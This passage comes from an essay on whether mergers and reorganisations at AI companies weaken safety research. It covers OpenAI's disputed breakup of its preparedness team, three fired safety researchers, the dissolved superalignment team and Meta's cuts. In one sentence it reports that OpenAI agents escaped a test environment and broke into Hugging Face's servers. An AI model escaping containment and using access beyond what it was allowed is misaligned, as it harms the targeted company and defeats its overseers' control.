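A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) first reported this as fact and then added OpenAI's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, explaining that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

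The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. In both, senior staff are in charge of separate risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts disagree about whether a team still combines the separate assessments, which matters because some risks cross subjects. For example, a model that can break into computers might use that skill to get dangerous biological data, and two specialists who each checked only their own subject could both miss this. If Jain's group combines the assessments, the denial is right on the most important point.

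OpenAI's critics have a stronger case over the timing of the reported change. It came weeks after a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and according to Constantin, the company described the change as streamlining before the sale. That looks a little like the shareholder pressure that cut published science at other companies, though OpenAI didn't have public shareholders yet.

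### Three dismissals

News broke at the start of October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

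Korbak said the reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

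Outsiders can't tell who is right. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a report that at least some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company could reasonably want to protect. Nolan also quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy organisation LawAI, who said that California law protects employees who report concerns to the government or inside the company, but not those who take them to private groups. The dismissals could have been lawful and still have harmed research.

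The dismissals removed only three of the roughly 200 safety staff that Olson counted at OpenAI, but the indirect loss may be larger. The three wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals had chilled its culture of open disagreement. Researchers who stayed at Microsoft's other laboratories had a similar reason to become cautious after the Silicon Valley closure. A safety researcher who expects trouble for sharing too much with an outside evaluator will share less, and that would not show up in staff numbers or paper counts.

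OpenAI had also cut a whole alignment programme without a merger. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how to control systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. This is the best-documented loss of long-horizon alignment research at an AI company, and it happened under the same chief executive who had made the promise.

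### Meta and the testing start-ups

Meta's October 2025 job cuts are only partly relevant. That June, Meta had paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. Four months later, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR, the laboratory it had set up in 2013 for fundamental research, and others in product and infrastructure teams. It spared the newest group, which Wang had built to train Meta's largest models. Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder, announced the next month that he was leaving.

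The cuts at FAIR fell on the buyer's existing staff, as they did when Roche closed its own sites after buying the rest of Genentech. FAIR is also the only case here in which an outsider joined through a purchase and took charge of the buyer's researchers. But FAIR was not mainly an alignment laboratory, so its case is evidence about long-horizon AI research in general.

Some AI developers have bought or hired whole teams that build tools for testing models. In April 2025 OpenAI hired the team behind Context.ai, and in August Anthropic hired the founders of Humanloop and about a dozen of their staff. Both start-ups made tools that helped other companies check how well their AI products worked, and both shut those tools down, leaving their customers without them. The buyers wanted the teams' skills rather than to stop a rival. Neither start-up was doing long-horizon research, so these cases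 are weak evidence of what would happen to a company that was.

### Can these cases show what mergers do?

| Company | Reporting lines | Jobs | Computing power | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility staff moved in (2024) and out (2026) | Research staff grew, but hiring fell relative to departures | Model building moved into one unit; safety's share unknown | Stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on some papers |
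| xAI | Part of SpaceX from February 2026 | Safety leaders left before the merger; about 60 video and image staff laid off after it | Owner sells capacity to Anthropic | First model cards came before the merger |
| OpenAI | Safety placed under research (2026) | Three safety researchers dismissed | 20% promised to one team in 2023; team dissolved in 2024 | One safety report weeks late in 2025 |
| Meta | New head of AI after buying a stake in Scale AI | About 600 cut, some in fundamental research | Safety's share unknown | Effect unknown |

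With so few companies, similar outcomes can easily be a coincidence. Suppose any large AI developer has a 60% chance of losing its head of safety within two years, merger or not. Two merged companies would both lose theirs 36% of the time. If mergers raised the chance to 90%, both would lose theirs 81% of the time. Seeing both lose theirs would therefore only slightly more than double the odds that mergers have this effect. Someone who started out 50% sure should end up about 69% sure, and less sure after allowing for the fact that OpenAI lost its head of safety too.

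The companies also can't serve as matched controls for each other. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 pushed Google to merge its laboratories and pushed everyone to hurry, so it caused both the merger and much of what followed. Zeki reports 2 hires per departure at DeepMind, against 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic, but the last two figures are for 2025, and both companies were growing from a much smaller base. Without their figures for 2023, we can't separate DeepMind's trend from the industry's. Zeki's published series also starts in the quarter of the merger, so there is no earlier figure for DeepMind.

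A few cases can still rule out some explanations. The SpaceX merger didn't cause Mu, Stark and Chen to leave, because they had already gone, though xAI's merger with X in March 2025 might have contributed. OpenAI shows that a company can lose its safety leaders or dissolve an alignment team without a merger. That fits the prediction that reorganisations without a merger will account for more such losses than mergers will, but this was easy to predict because few leading developers have merged.

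Neither merger tests the argument that fewer competitors would leave more time for safety, because neither reduced the number of competitors. Google's two laboratories already had the same owner, and SpaceX had no frontier models of its own.
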